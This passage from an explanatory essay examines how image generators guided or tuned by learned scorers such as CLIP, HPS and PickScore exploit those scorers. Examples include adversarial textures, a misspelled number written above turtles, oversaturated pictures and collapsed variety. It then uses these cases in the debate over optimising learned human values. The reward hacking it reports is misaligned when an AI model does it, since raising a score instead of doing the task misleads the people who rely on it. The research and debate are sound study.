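At $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the caption, and a larger $\gamma$ goes further in the same direction. The difference in brackets approximates, up to a factor, the direction in which

$$\log\frac{p(x_t\mid c)}{p(x_t)}$$

changes most quickly. By Bayes' rule, this quantity measures how strongly the picture points to the caption, so it takes the place of the CLIP score. But it comes from the generator, and a faint pattern that raises CLIP's score has no particular reason to raise it too.

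Nichol and colleagues showed people pairs of images generated from COCO captions and asked which looked more like a photograph or which fitted the caption better. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted the answers to Elo ratings, as used in chess. They had already used earlier ratings to find the best guidance strength for each method.

| Guidance | Photorealism | Match to caption |
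|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A lead of $d$ Elo points corresponds to a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so we would expect people to prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71 per cent of the time for realism and 62 per cent of the time for how well the image matches the caption.

As the team increased the strength of each kind of guidance, CLIP guidance raised the average CLIP score much more than the other method did at a similar level of realism. They measured realism by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures. The CLIP scores came from OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, not the noise-trained model that guided the search. This was only a weak independent check, though, because half of the guiding model's main training data came from the collection used for the public CLIP.

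The team's explanation is that CLIP guidance finds adversarial examples for the scoring model instead of matching the prompt better. The ratings show that the higher score didn't mean a better picture. But for matching the caption, CLIP guidance was rated 135 points above no guidance, equivalent to winning 69 per cent of comparisons, so a good part of the gain was real. The ratings can't show what the rest consists of. It could be faint patterns, but CLIP might also give higher scores to visible things that people don't care for, such as repeated objects. Scoring altered copies of the pictures, or using a judge unrelated to CLIP, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

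CLIP did better when it only had to choose between finished pictures. It can score a large batch from DALL-E, such as 256 pictures, and select the best. In one of the GLIDE team's comparisons, people thought GLIDE's picture matched the caption better than DALL-E's 80 per cent of the time when CLIP had not selected DALL-E's picture, and 69 per cent when it had. Selection made DALL-E's pictures match the caption better but not look more realistic. Unlike a gradient search, selection is also very unlikely to find a picture that the generator would produce once in a million attempts. Many of the meaningless high-scoring pictures are presumably that rare.

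### Why VQGAN-CLIP won in another study

Crowson and colleagues found nearly the opposite a few months later. They asked people to rate how well pictures fitted twelve prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, GLIDE with CLIP guidance 3.3, GLIDE with classifier-free guidance 2.3, and minDALL-E, a smaller, independent version of DALL-E, 2.7. VQGAN takes no text itself, but with CLIP guiding it, it scored higher than generators trained on captions. GLIDE also scored higher with CLIP than without it.

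OpenAI had refused access to the large GLIDE model, so the team in this study used the released version, which has a base model of only 300 million parameters. OpenAI had removed pictures of people from its training data, along with some violent images and hate symbols. The smaller size probably explains only part of the gap. When Nichol and colleagues compared their large model with a 300-million-parameter one trained on the full data, the large one was rated better at matching the caption in about 60 per cent of comparisons. The filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model of the same size even at drawing an orange triangle, which no filter was meant to remove. Nichol and colleagues suspect this was because its dataset was smaller.

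The prompts differed as well. COCO captions describe everyday photographs, whereas Crowson and colleagues mostly asked for art, such as "the Tower of Babel by J.M.W. Turner". In a separate trial with "Rice farming by Hokusai", the released GLIDE models made pictures that clearly showed rice fields but looked like photographs. Crowson and colleagues considered this a failure because the pictures had nothing in common with Hokusai's work. They also told their raters to score a good-looking picture that missed the prompt below a poor one that matched it. Nichol and colleagues asked about realism separately, and realism was not the aim of VQGAN-CLIP.

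These differences can also explain why CLIP guidance worked better than classifier-free guidance for the released GLIDE. Classifier-free guidance can only exaggerate what the generator has learned about a caption. The released generator had learned less about artists and styles, while the CLIP model released with it was trained on the same filtered data plus a filtered version of CLIP's original training set. CLIP therefore probably added information that the released generator lacked, whereas the large GLIDE had already learned enough to do better without it.

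A test by Nichol and colleagues supports this reading. They combined the filtered generator with the public CLIP, whose training data did include people, and the prompt "a happy person" produced an image with face-like shapes. Without CLIP, the generator had not produced a recognisable person in any of their tests, and its training data had contained hardly any people, so the shapes must have come largely from CLIP. The image would be weaker evidence about CLIP if the generator could draw people on its own.

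The ratings in the VQGAN-CLIP study have some weaknesses. The team chose the prompts based on experience with these models, though without knowing how each model would do on them. They don't report the number of raters, but each picture probably got six ratings, because all 48 averages in their table end in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8, as averages of six ratings would. But the team showed the best of five attempts for each rival and only the first attempt for VQGAN-CLIP, which still had the highest average on eleven of the twelve prompts.

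The raters took no part in the search, so a pattern tuned to CLIP can't explain their approval. Their approval suggests that CLIP had learned a good deal about artistic styles and that, for prompts like these, a search through VQGAN could express that knowledge in images. The team also ran six pictures in the styles of named artists through Google's reverse image search, and each time the most similar image was a real painting by that artist. This supports the same conclusion as long as Google's search doesn't share CLIP's weaknesses.

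### Generators that no longer climb the score

A generator that takes text as an input doesn't need to search for a picture with a high CLIP score. It learns from captioned pictures, and its training doesn't reward that score, so nothing pushes the score far beyond the range of ordinary pictures. GLIDE works this way when it runs without CLIP guidance, using its own text encoder. Other systems kept CLIP's vectors but used them as inputs. Ramesh and colleagues cite a diffusion model that Crowson trained in 2021 to generate pictures from CLIP's text vectors, and their own unCLIP generates them from CLIP's image vectors.

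unCLIP works in two stages. A network called the prior takes a caption and produces a CLIP image vector $z$ that might belong to a fitting picture. The decoder then draws a picture from $z$. If $y$ is the caption,

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y).$$

The modality gap is one reason for the extra stage. The decoder was trained on image vectors, and text vectors lie in a different region, so they are unfamiliar inputs. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder text vectors anyway, the pictures were reasonable, but their FID was 16.55 (lower is better), compared with 7.99 for a small version of the full system and 9.16 for a decoder trained on text vectors from the start.

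CLIP's score still plays a minor part in unCLIP. In one version, the prior takes a target score between the caption and the image vector as input, and the team tried targets in the top 50, 30, 15 or 5 per cent of scores. The top 50 per cent worked best. In the other version, the prior produces two vectors and the program keeps the one with the higher score. A mild preference for high scores therefore helped, but targeting the highest scores brought no further benefit, even with vectors from a network trained to produce realistic ones.

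Without the search, unCLIP's pictures fit their captions no better than GLIDE's. With the second version of the prior, people preferred unCLIP to GLIDE 48.9 per cent of the time for realism, 45.3 per cent for the match to the caption and 70.5 per cent for variety. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for one caption converge on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. In unCLIP, the image vector fixes the main content before guidance affects the decoder, so different vectors still give different scenes.

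CLIP-guided pictures often spell out prompts that never asked for text, but when Ramesh and colleagues requested "A sign that says deep learning", unCLIP produced signs with garbled letters. They suggest that CLIP's vector may not record spelling precisely, and that the text encoder makes this worse by receiving words in multi-letter pieces. This is compatible with the evidence that CLIP can identify a printed word among thousands, because identifying a word only requires enough information to tell it from the alternatives, whereas drawing it requires every letter in the right order. Guided search has an easier task because it can keep adjusting the letters until CLIP recognises them.

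Other errors, such as unCLIP's swapped colours, probably remain because the CLIP vector lacks the information needed to avoid them, and a better decoder can't restore it. Removing the search gets rid of pictures made by pushing a score to an extreme, but CLIP still confuses the same things in ordinary pictures. Some later methods bring the extreme scores back by training the generator to raise a score.

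## Do later scoring models still reward the wrong pictures?

CLIP guidance raises the score of one picture and leaves the generator unchanged. Since 2023, researchers have also used scores to change the generator. They score the pictures that a trained text-to-image model makes for many prompts, then adjust its weights so that later pictures score higher. Users then get higher-scoring pictures without running a search, but any weakness in the scorer can affect every picture the generator makes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the pictures get worse.

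### Scorers that learned from people's choices

Many of the scorers are built on CLIP. PickScore is a large CLIP model (ViT-H/14) fine-tuned on more than 500,000 human preferences between pictures made from the same prompt. HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, is the same type of CLIP model fine-tuned on a different collection of preferences. ImageReward uses BLIP instead. The LAION aesthetics predictor uses only a picture's CLIP vector to estimate how people would rate it, so it ignores the prompt. Plain CLIP is also still in use. *AdaGRPO* (2026) trained generators with CLIP and a newer version of HPS together.

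There are two main ways to tune a generator with such a scorer. One works back through the scorer and the denoising steps to find how each of the generator's weights affects the score. This is CLIP guidance with the weights in the role of $z$. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision and change the weights $\theta$ in the direction

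$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the score of the finished picture $x_0$. Steps that led to a high score become more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use the scorer's gradient, so it can only find high-scoring pictures among those the generator draws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis that this makes it less prone to reward hacking. It can still raise a score substantially. For the prompt "wolf", Black and colleagues' untuned model averaged 5.95 on the aesthetics predictor. Guidance with the predictor's gradients raised this to 6.14, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.63. Training on this score also turned naturalistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings.

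### A number written above the turtles

Black and colleagues also used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to score how well pictures matched their prompts. LLaVA described each picture, and a language model measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, had never drawn correctly.

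Training the generator on scores based on LLaVA's descriptions worked less well for prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In the published example, the letters "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, after the attacks on CLIP, and LLaVA relies on a CLIP image encoder. They give an example but no rate, so it is unclear how often the generator did this. Painting over the letters and asking LLaVA for a new description would show how much the letters contributed to the score.

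A scorer that counts objects leaves no reason to write the number. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an object detector. For counting prompts the score was

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}.$$

Accuracy rose from 50 to 95 per cent on counting and from 24 to 99 per cent on object positions. The test used the same kind of detection as the training, so some of the gain may be specific to the detector. On another benchmark with quite different objects, the counting score rose only from 0.59 to 0.68. Still, the generator evidently could learn to count better when its training score depended on the objects.

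### What a penalty for leaving the original generator achieves

The detector had a weakness of its own, since it checks whether objects are present and not whether the picture looks good. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,c)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned generator's distribution is from the original's. If the penalty applied directly to finished pictures, the ideal result would have the same form as guided diffusion, with the original text-to-image model as the generator prior and $1/\beta$ as the guidance scale.

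The team tuned separate generators with three scorers, with and without the penalty. It then used other models to judge the generators' pictures for a separate set of prompts. DeQA rates image quality, and UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that judges both quality and the match to the prompt. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Scorer used in training | Penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
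|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Object detector | No | 0.95 (from 0.63) | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Object detector | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text recognition | No | 0.93 (from 0.59) | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text recognition | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 (from 21.72) | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

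For the detector and the text-recognition program, the penalty preserved almost all of the image quality and barely reduced performance on the trained task, although training took longer. Without the penalty, the held-out scorers clearly showed that image quality had fallen. *GARDO* (2025) reports the same loss of quality when a generator is trained to write requested words, such as a name on a storefront, with text recognition as its only scorer.

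With PickScore, the held-out scores did not reveal a problem. Every score improved even without the penalty, but the pictures had converged on a single style, and different random starts gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore and the held-out scorers overlap in what they measure. But even a fully independent scorer would have missed the fault if it rated one picture at a time, because each picture could be good on its own.

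Loss of variety follows from the objective. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows that if training scores each picture separately, without any constraint, the generator ends up making only the type of picture with the highest average score. This effect could turn a slight association between students and men into 98 pictures of men out of 100. In CLIP guidance it affects one search at a time, but in training it changes the generator itself.

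Another common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to keep the model's choices random by keeping their entropy high. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that variety collapsed in tuned generators even though this entropy stayed constant. That makes sense because the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size at each step, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread. The generator can therefore steer every run towards the same picture without changing the entropy.

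The penalty on distance from the original generator preserves some variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared tuning with and without it for two generators and two scorers, PickScore and HPSv2. With the penalty, the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set, was 6 to 19 per cent higher.

Researchers disagree about how useful the penalty is. Black and colleagues left it out and picked the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate, citing work on language models that suggested the two approaches might be equivalent. Liu and colleagues found that they were not, because training with the penalty reached the same high score without the damage. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, saw little difference and omitted the penalty by default. The formula above may explain why the penalty could work well in one case and poorly in another.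 The penalty is large for a fault that the original generator seldom produces, but small for one that it produces readily, such as an extra person or a strong colour. Liu and colleagues still report occasional reward hacking on certain prompts despite the penalty.

### Combining scorers

Xue and colleagues instead used plain CLIP as a second scorer. Generators they trained on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to make unnatural, "oily" pictures, and adding CLIP kept the pictures more realistic. The table shows their results for FLUX, a recent text-to-image model. Pick-a-Pic is a score based on the human preferences used to train PickScore, and GenEval is the object-detection test that Liu and colleagues also used.

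| Training | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | Pick-a-Pic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX with HPS alone made it worse at drawing the requested objects, and adding CLIP reversed the decline. The detector wasn't used in training, so this is good evidence that CLIP really helped. Plain CLIP can be a useful check on a scorer that overvalues attractive pictures, even though it is easy to fool when used alone.

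The Pick-a-Pic score rose in both cases, so it didn't reveal the problem, probably because it is so closely related to HPS. The damage also depended on the generator. Training the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS alone raised its GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521, perhaps because that model had more room to improve.

Hong and colleagues found that combining scorers helped less. They tuned Janus-Pro, a small model that doesn't use diffusion, in four ways: with HPS, with an object detector, with a vision-language model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and with HPS and the detector together. Tuning with HPS alone led to vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate content. The detector and the vision-language model favoured simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

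All four versions also drew bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with a visible defect and one without. HPS gave the higher score to the picture without the defect in 53 per cent of pairs, the aesthetics predictor in 42 per cent and ImageReward in 68 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

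These figures show that the scorers often fail to penalise the defects, but not that training a generator with them caused the defects. A small generator may have drawn bad hands before this training. On a separate benchmark, training with HPS raised the realism score from 0.36 to 0.45. The team then wrote a question about unrealistic details for a vision-language model, refined it automatically on about 200 example pictures, and added the answer to the score. This new scorer favoured the picture without the defect in 80 per cent of the pairs. Using it alongside HPS raised realism to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A scorer designed for a fault that people have already identified can evidently reduce it.

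### Small differences become large ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observed oversaturation with HPSv2 and unnaturally dark pictures with UnifiedReward, while the scores kept rising. They blame a step in GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that most of these studies use. GRPO makes a group of pictures for one prompt and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training favours the picture:

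$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four pictures score 0.340, 0.341, 0.342 and 0.343. The best one gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as if the gaps were fifty times as large. Differences too small to mean anything therefore influence training as much as real ones. If slightly darker pictures tend to score 0.001 higher, training keeps making pictures darker.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues have a model compare the pictures two at a time and use each picture's share of wins as its score. They report that this substantially reduces the faults and improves the match to prompts, but their explanation seems incomplete. Four clearly ranked pictures win none, a third, two thirds and all of their comparisons, so the best one again gets an advantage of 1.34, however small the differences were. If the comparing model consistently picked darker pictures, training would still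 make the pictures darker. More of the benefit may come from the model judging better when it is given both pictures side by side.

### Changing only the starting noise

A generator can't lose its variety or its sense of what pictures look like if its weights stay fixed. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, kept the generator unchanged and searched for a better starting noise $\varepsilon$ for each picture. They used models that turn noise into a picture in a single step, which makes the gradient easy to calculate. The search raises

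$$\sum_i\lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\Big[(d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\|-\tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2\Big],$$

where the $R_i$ are HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, and $d$ is the number of values in the noise. The term in square brackets is highest when the noise has a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is typical of random noise. It doesn't restrict the direction, so the noise could still be unusual in other ways. The search also stops after 50 steps, because the team did not want the highest possible score, which might come from an adversarial picture.

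This setup resembles CLIP guidance with BigGAN, except that the generator already takes text. One comparison, using SD-Turbo (a fast version of Stable Diffusion) and 50 prompts that assign colours to objects, found a milder form of the old pattern.

| Scorers in the search | CLIP score | Correct colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | 60.4 |
| CLIP | 0.483 | 70.1 |
| All four | 0.437 | 82.1 |

Searching with CLIP alone gave the highest CLIP score but less than half the improvement in colours. In a larger test it also lowered the aesthetic rating from 5.65 to 5.48, while searching with all four scorers together raised it slightly. The colour test is not fully independent, because it uses a version of BLIP, the model behind ImageReward. But much of the improvement was real, because the combined search also raised SD-Turbo's average on GenEval, which uses an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62.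 People also preferred the combined search's pictures to plain SD-Turbo's in 77 per cent of comparisons.

Eyring and colleagues also left out each scorer in turn and used it to evaluate the pictures. With SD-Turbo, the omitted scorer rated 80 to 95 per cent of the pictures higher than before. This evidence is less convincing than the detector or the human ratings because three of the four scorers are CLIP models of the same size.

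Variety did not collapse but increased slightly, as the average DINO similarity between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Each search makes a limited change to its own random start, and nothing carries over to the next picture.

A fixed generator is not enough by itself, since BigGAN was also fixed when its picture of a dog got a cat's score in *FuseDream*. Here the short search and the mix of scorers probably also helped, but the experiments don't separate their effects from the generator's. The team also briefly tried the aesthetics predictor as the search objective and found that higher scores did not always mean better-looking pictures.

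The search could not correct errors that the scorers fail to detect. SD-Turbo's accuracy in positioning objects rose only from 7 to 12 per cent. CLIP cannot reliably tell left from right, and scorers derived from it may have inherited the weakness. When Liu and colleagues changed a generator's weights using a detector that does check positions, accuracy approached 100 per cent. The two studies used different generators and methods, but the scorer probably explains much of the difference.

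### Old faults and new ones

The clearest similarity to pictures from 2021 is writing in place of the requested content, as in the misspelled number above the turtles and the words in VQGAN+CLIP's pictures. Duplicated limbs resemble the repeated objects in early CLIP-guided pictures, but their cause is less certain because the generator may already have produced such limbs before tuning.

Oversaturated and oily pictures seem to have a newer cause. HPS was trained on human preferences, and people often choose the more vivid of two pictures. This small preference becomes a fault when training pushes it to an extreme. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives another example, in which the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but a generator tuned on HPSv3 added a person and still got a high score. An attractive person may raise preference scores for many prompts, whatever they ask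 for, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The loss of variety is an older problem, since CLIP searches also gave nearly uniform results, but it is more serious when it affects a whole generator.

None of this work has settled the problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping early avoids the collapse but doesn't address its causes, and *PAST* (August 2026) still calls reward hacking in these models unresolved.

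The meaningless textures of 2021 are largely missing from these studies. Black and colleagues got pure noise, but only by rewarding pictures for being hard to compress, which noise is. With learned scorers, reinforcement learning is unlikely to find such textures, for the same reason that selecting among finished pictures is unlikely to find them. Faint patterns in otherwise normal pictures are harder to rule out, because people found most of the faults in these studies by looking, and nobody would notice a faint pattern that way.

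## What can be inferred about machine concepts and human values?

People who have studied CLIP-guided pictures disagree about whether the odd ones reveal faults in CLIP's concepts or result from the search used to make them. The question matters outside image-making because some researchers expect AI systems to learn human values from examples, much as CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. A similar failure in learning values could do serious harm.

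### Rival explanations of the same pictures

Goh and colleagues blame abstraction for CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks, which OpenAI's announcement of their neuron study discusses under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". On this account, CLIP's last layers group images by loosely related ideas, which lets the model connect a thing with its written name but also makes it easy to mislead with writing. Some of the groupings are offensive. One neuron connects the Middle East with terrorism, and another responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

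This explains the written words in CLIP-guided pictures better than it explains the textures. A word shares an idea with the thing it names, but CLIP can also score a noise pattern as a better match for the titles of ten famous paintings than the paintings themselves, though a person can see nothing that the pattern and the paintings share. Studying single neurons also doesn't reveal everything CLIP has learned. The team found that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they found no neuron for the city. They suspect that this knowledge is spread over many neurons.

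Snell says one can treat CLIP as an alien brain with its own view of the world, or treat its pictures as a "statistical average of the internet". He prefers the alien brain because the pictures are so weird. He also doubts the statistical view's assumption that CLIP reproduces the patterns in its data with little error.

But weird pictures are consistent with both views. Even if CLIP had learned the proportions in its data exactly, searching for the image with the highest CLIP score would exaggerate them. Much of the weirdness also came from the generators. Snell himself writes that replacing BigGAN with VQGAN was almost like gaining a new artist, although CLIP's role had not changed.

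Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may be "a symptom of optimization that ignores natural image structure" and not a basic limitation of models like CLIP. Their pictures show that an image can score highly and still be recognisable. However, CLIP doesn't score such images higher than unrecognisable ones, so Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search towards them. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why their method works.

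A year earlier, Fort (2024) put more of the blame on the models, arguing in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* that adversarial examples expose a stark mismatch between human vision and what the machine has learned. The two positions are compatible, since a model can score strange images wrongly even if a careful search avoids them. A commenter on the post points out that the attack on CLIP in Fort's accompanying paper is nearly identical to VQGAN+CLIP, a method for making art. Both raise the CLIP score averaged over altered copies of the image and limit how far the search can go, but the attack changes pixels and VQGAN+CLIP changes the generator's grid.

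The textures may not be errors by the standard of the model's training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial examples. Such a training set could contain, for example, photographs of birds altered so that a model classifies them as bicycles and labelled "bicycle", along with bicycles altered and labelled as birds. The new classifier still did well on unaltered photographs, so the faint patterns added to the training images must carry real information about what ordinary photographs show. A texture with a high CLIP score could be a concentration of such patterns, although the experiment didn't use CLIP.

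Kazemi and colleagues are more cautious, warning that the faults they found by using CLIP to generate images may not appear in its other uses. They still think the faults give clues about the training data and can alert developers who build on CLIP. Some faults clearly carry over, since CLIP also confuses word order and follows misleading labels when it only has to choose a caption. The evidence for others is weak. The team found several sexual words among the 200 words nearest to an ordinary web photograph of the actress whose name lies close to such words, but chance alone could explain that.

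### The argument about learned values

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers worry about a failure like CLIP's in a system that has learned its goal from examples. The argument has four premises:

1. A model can learn a concept well enough to be right in almost every ordinary case, and still give its highest score to something that doesn't fit the concept.
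2. A strong optimizer, meaning a system that searches widely and effectively for a high score, tends to find such cases.
3. People may build powerful AI systems that use a learned model of human values as the score to maximise.
4. An outcome that scores highly because of an error in that model may contain little that people value.

If all four are true, such a system could do great harm even though its model of human values had passed every ordinary test.

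CLIP-guided pictures support the premises about learned concepts and strong optimizers. CLIP classifies most photographs correctly, yet an unrecognisable image can score higher on the photographs' own labels than nearly all of the photographs do. Other networks have the same problem, even with data other than photographs. Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres.

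Fort explains how errors can be both rare and numerous. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, at 256 levels for each colour value. Even if only one in $10^{1{,}000}$ fooled a model, about $10^{361{,}507}$ pictures would still fool it. Random testing would never find one, but a search that follows the gradient can find one in minutes. A test on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor predictor of what a deliberate search will find.

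The premise about bad outcomes has a separate source, *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that human values have several parts and that losing just one could make the future worthless. He imagines that a mind with nearly all human values but no boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be disastrous, not that this is true of every value.

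He expects the objection that any successful mind would need something like boredom. He answers that a mind needs to explore only as much as is useful, and can then repeat the best option it has found. He thinks the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, an essay on the same question, objects instead that things can be plentiful without being anyone's goal. For example, people today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. This is a fair point against the claim that everything unvalued would disappear, but it gives little reason to expect good things as by-products.

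How much an error matters depends on where it occurs. Let $U(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ really is, and let $V(x)=U(x)+e(x)$ be the learned score, where $e$ is the error. If $x^*$ is the best outcome and $\hat x$ the one with the highest learned score, then $V(\hat x)\ge V(x^*)$, and therefore

$$U(x^*)-U(\hat x)\le e(\hat x)-e(x^*).$$

If the error is never larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction, maximising the learned score loses at most $2\epsilon$. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because the search favours outcomes for which $e$ is large. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that a system maximising human values plus a small extra term would still produce a good world, and that values are fragile mainly when people first try to define them.

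*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different results under extreme optimization. Whether this is true depends on what "slightly" means. The formula above limits the damage if the error is small everywhere, but nothing limits it if the error is small only on familiar cases, as with CLIP.

### Faces with noses

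Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, doubts that learned values would lack a whole component of human values, as in Yudkowsky's examples. By the same reasoning, she writes, one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But a system that learns from photographs doesn't leave out noses. Grace shows eight unselected computer-generated faces, and none is obviously misshapen. People can leave something out when they write a list from memory, but she thinks a system that learned human values from plenty of data might come very close to them.

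Davis agrees that leaving one thing out now seems less likely, but thinks the realistic faces don't rule out another danger. A function that is accurate on natural inputs may fail once a system uses it to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. Programs that draw realistic faces produce new examples that resemble their training data rather than performing such a search, and a comment under Davis's essay notes that nobody would expect adversarial failures there. The relevant test would be to find the image that a face detector scores highest.

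GLIDE produces sensible pictures when it generates examples that fit a caption, while searching over pixels for the highest CLIP score usually gives noise. On this point, the CLIP evidence favours Grace's critics. But Croce and colleagues' search on a robust CLIP produced recognisable public figures without a generator, which gives her side some support. That search limited the total change to the image, so its pictures may still be far from the true maximum.

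Producing examples isn't always safer than searching. The same comment points out that asking a generator only for examples with a very high score amounts to optimization. A later comment gives the example of a video game in which random button presses almost never beat the first opponent. A program that learns from a million random games will see no wins. If someone asks it for a winning game, it has to go beyond its data, just as a search for an extreme score does. A generator's examples are trustworthy only if the request isn't too unusual.

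### A score that nobody trained for this purpose

Another reply is that CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, not to rate every possible image. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a high-scoring texture as CLIP's idea of a painting.

The reply is weaker against the argument about values. A model of human values would also learn from a limited set of cases and score unreliably far from them. Using the score as a goal makes this dangerous. PickScore and the Human Preference Score were trained to compare generated pictures made from the same prompt, which is much closer to how researchers later used them. Generators tuned on such scores still drifted towards a single style or oily, oversaturated colours. These faults are milder than meaningless noise, so a more suitable scorer may have helped, but the tuned generators were unlikely to produce noise anyway.

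### Systems that don't maximise a score

Grace also questions whether advanced AI would maximise anything. A utility maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected value on some fixed measure. Doing this perfectly takes more computation than any real system could perform, so every real system falls short. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier, and nothing in its design would lead it to become a better maximiser. Even a real maximiser would have little reason to gather power if its goal concerned only the near future, such as winning the current game of chess.

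She expects buyers to prefer such systems if stronger optimization tends to go wrong. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she concedes that the market would probably produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

The history of image generation fits both her hope and her concession. Text-to-image models that don't optimize a score replaced CLIP guidance in most uses, yet researchers soon began to tune them on learned scores, because moderate tuning improved the pictures. The same incentive could apply to AI systems that act in the world. A commenter on Davis's essay points out that companies want AI to find brilliant, unconventional solutions, which can look the same to the system as exploiting a flaw in its goal. The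 system's owners would welcome a spare server rack turned into a cable guide, but they would want other unconventional ideas ruled out. A weaker search lowers the risk of such exploits, but it may also miss the solutions companies want.

### Can better training remove the errors?

In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that ordinary machine learning would keep producing "weird squiggles", his term for the irregularities that adversarial examples expose. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a large enough model with enough data could probably become robust through adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool it.

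Two experiments in Davis's essay support Christiano's view. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in this way. When they searched for changes that would fool it, many of the changes made sense to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7. Gaziv and colleagues did something similar with photographs. They allowed changes of up to 30 units, on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that altered the robust models' answers also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers. Davis takes this as a sign that the irregularities can be removed, though he says he is not an expert and that it may be too early to decide.

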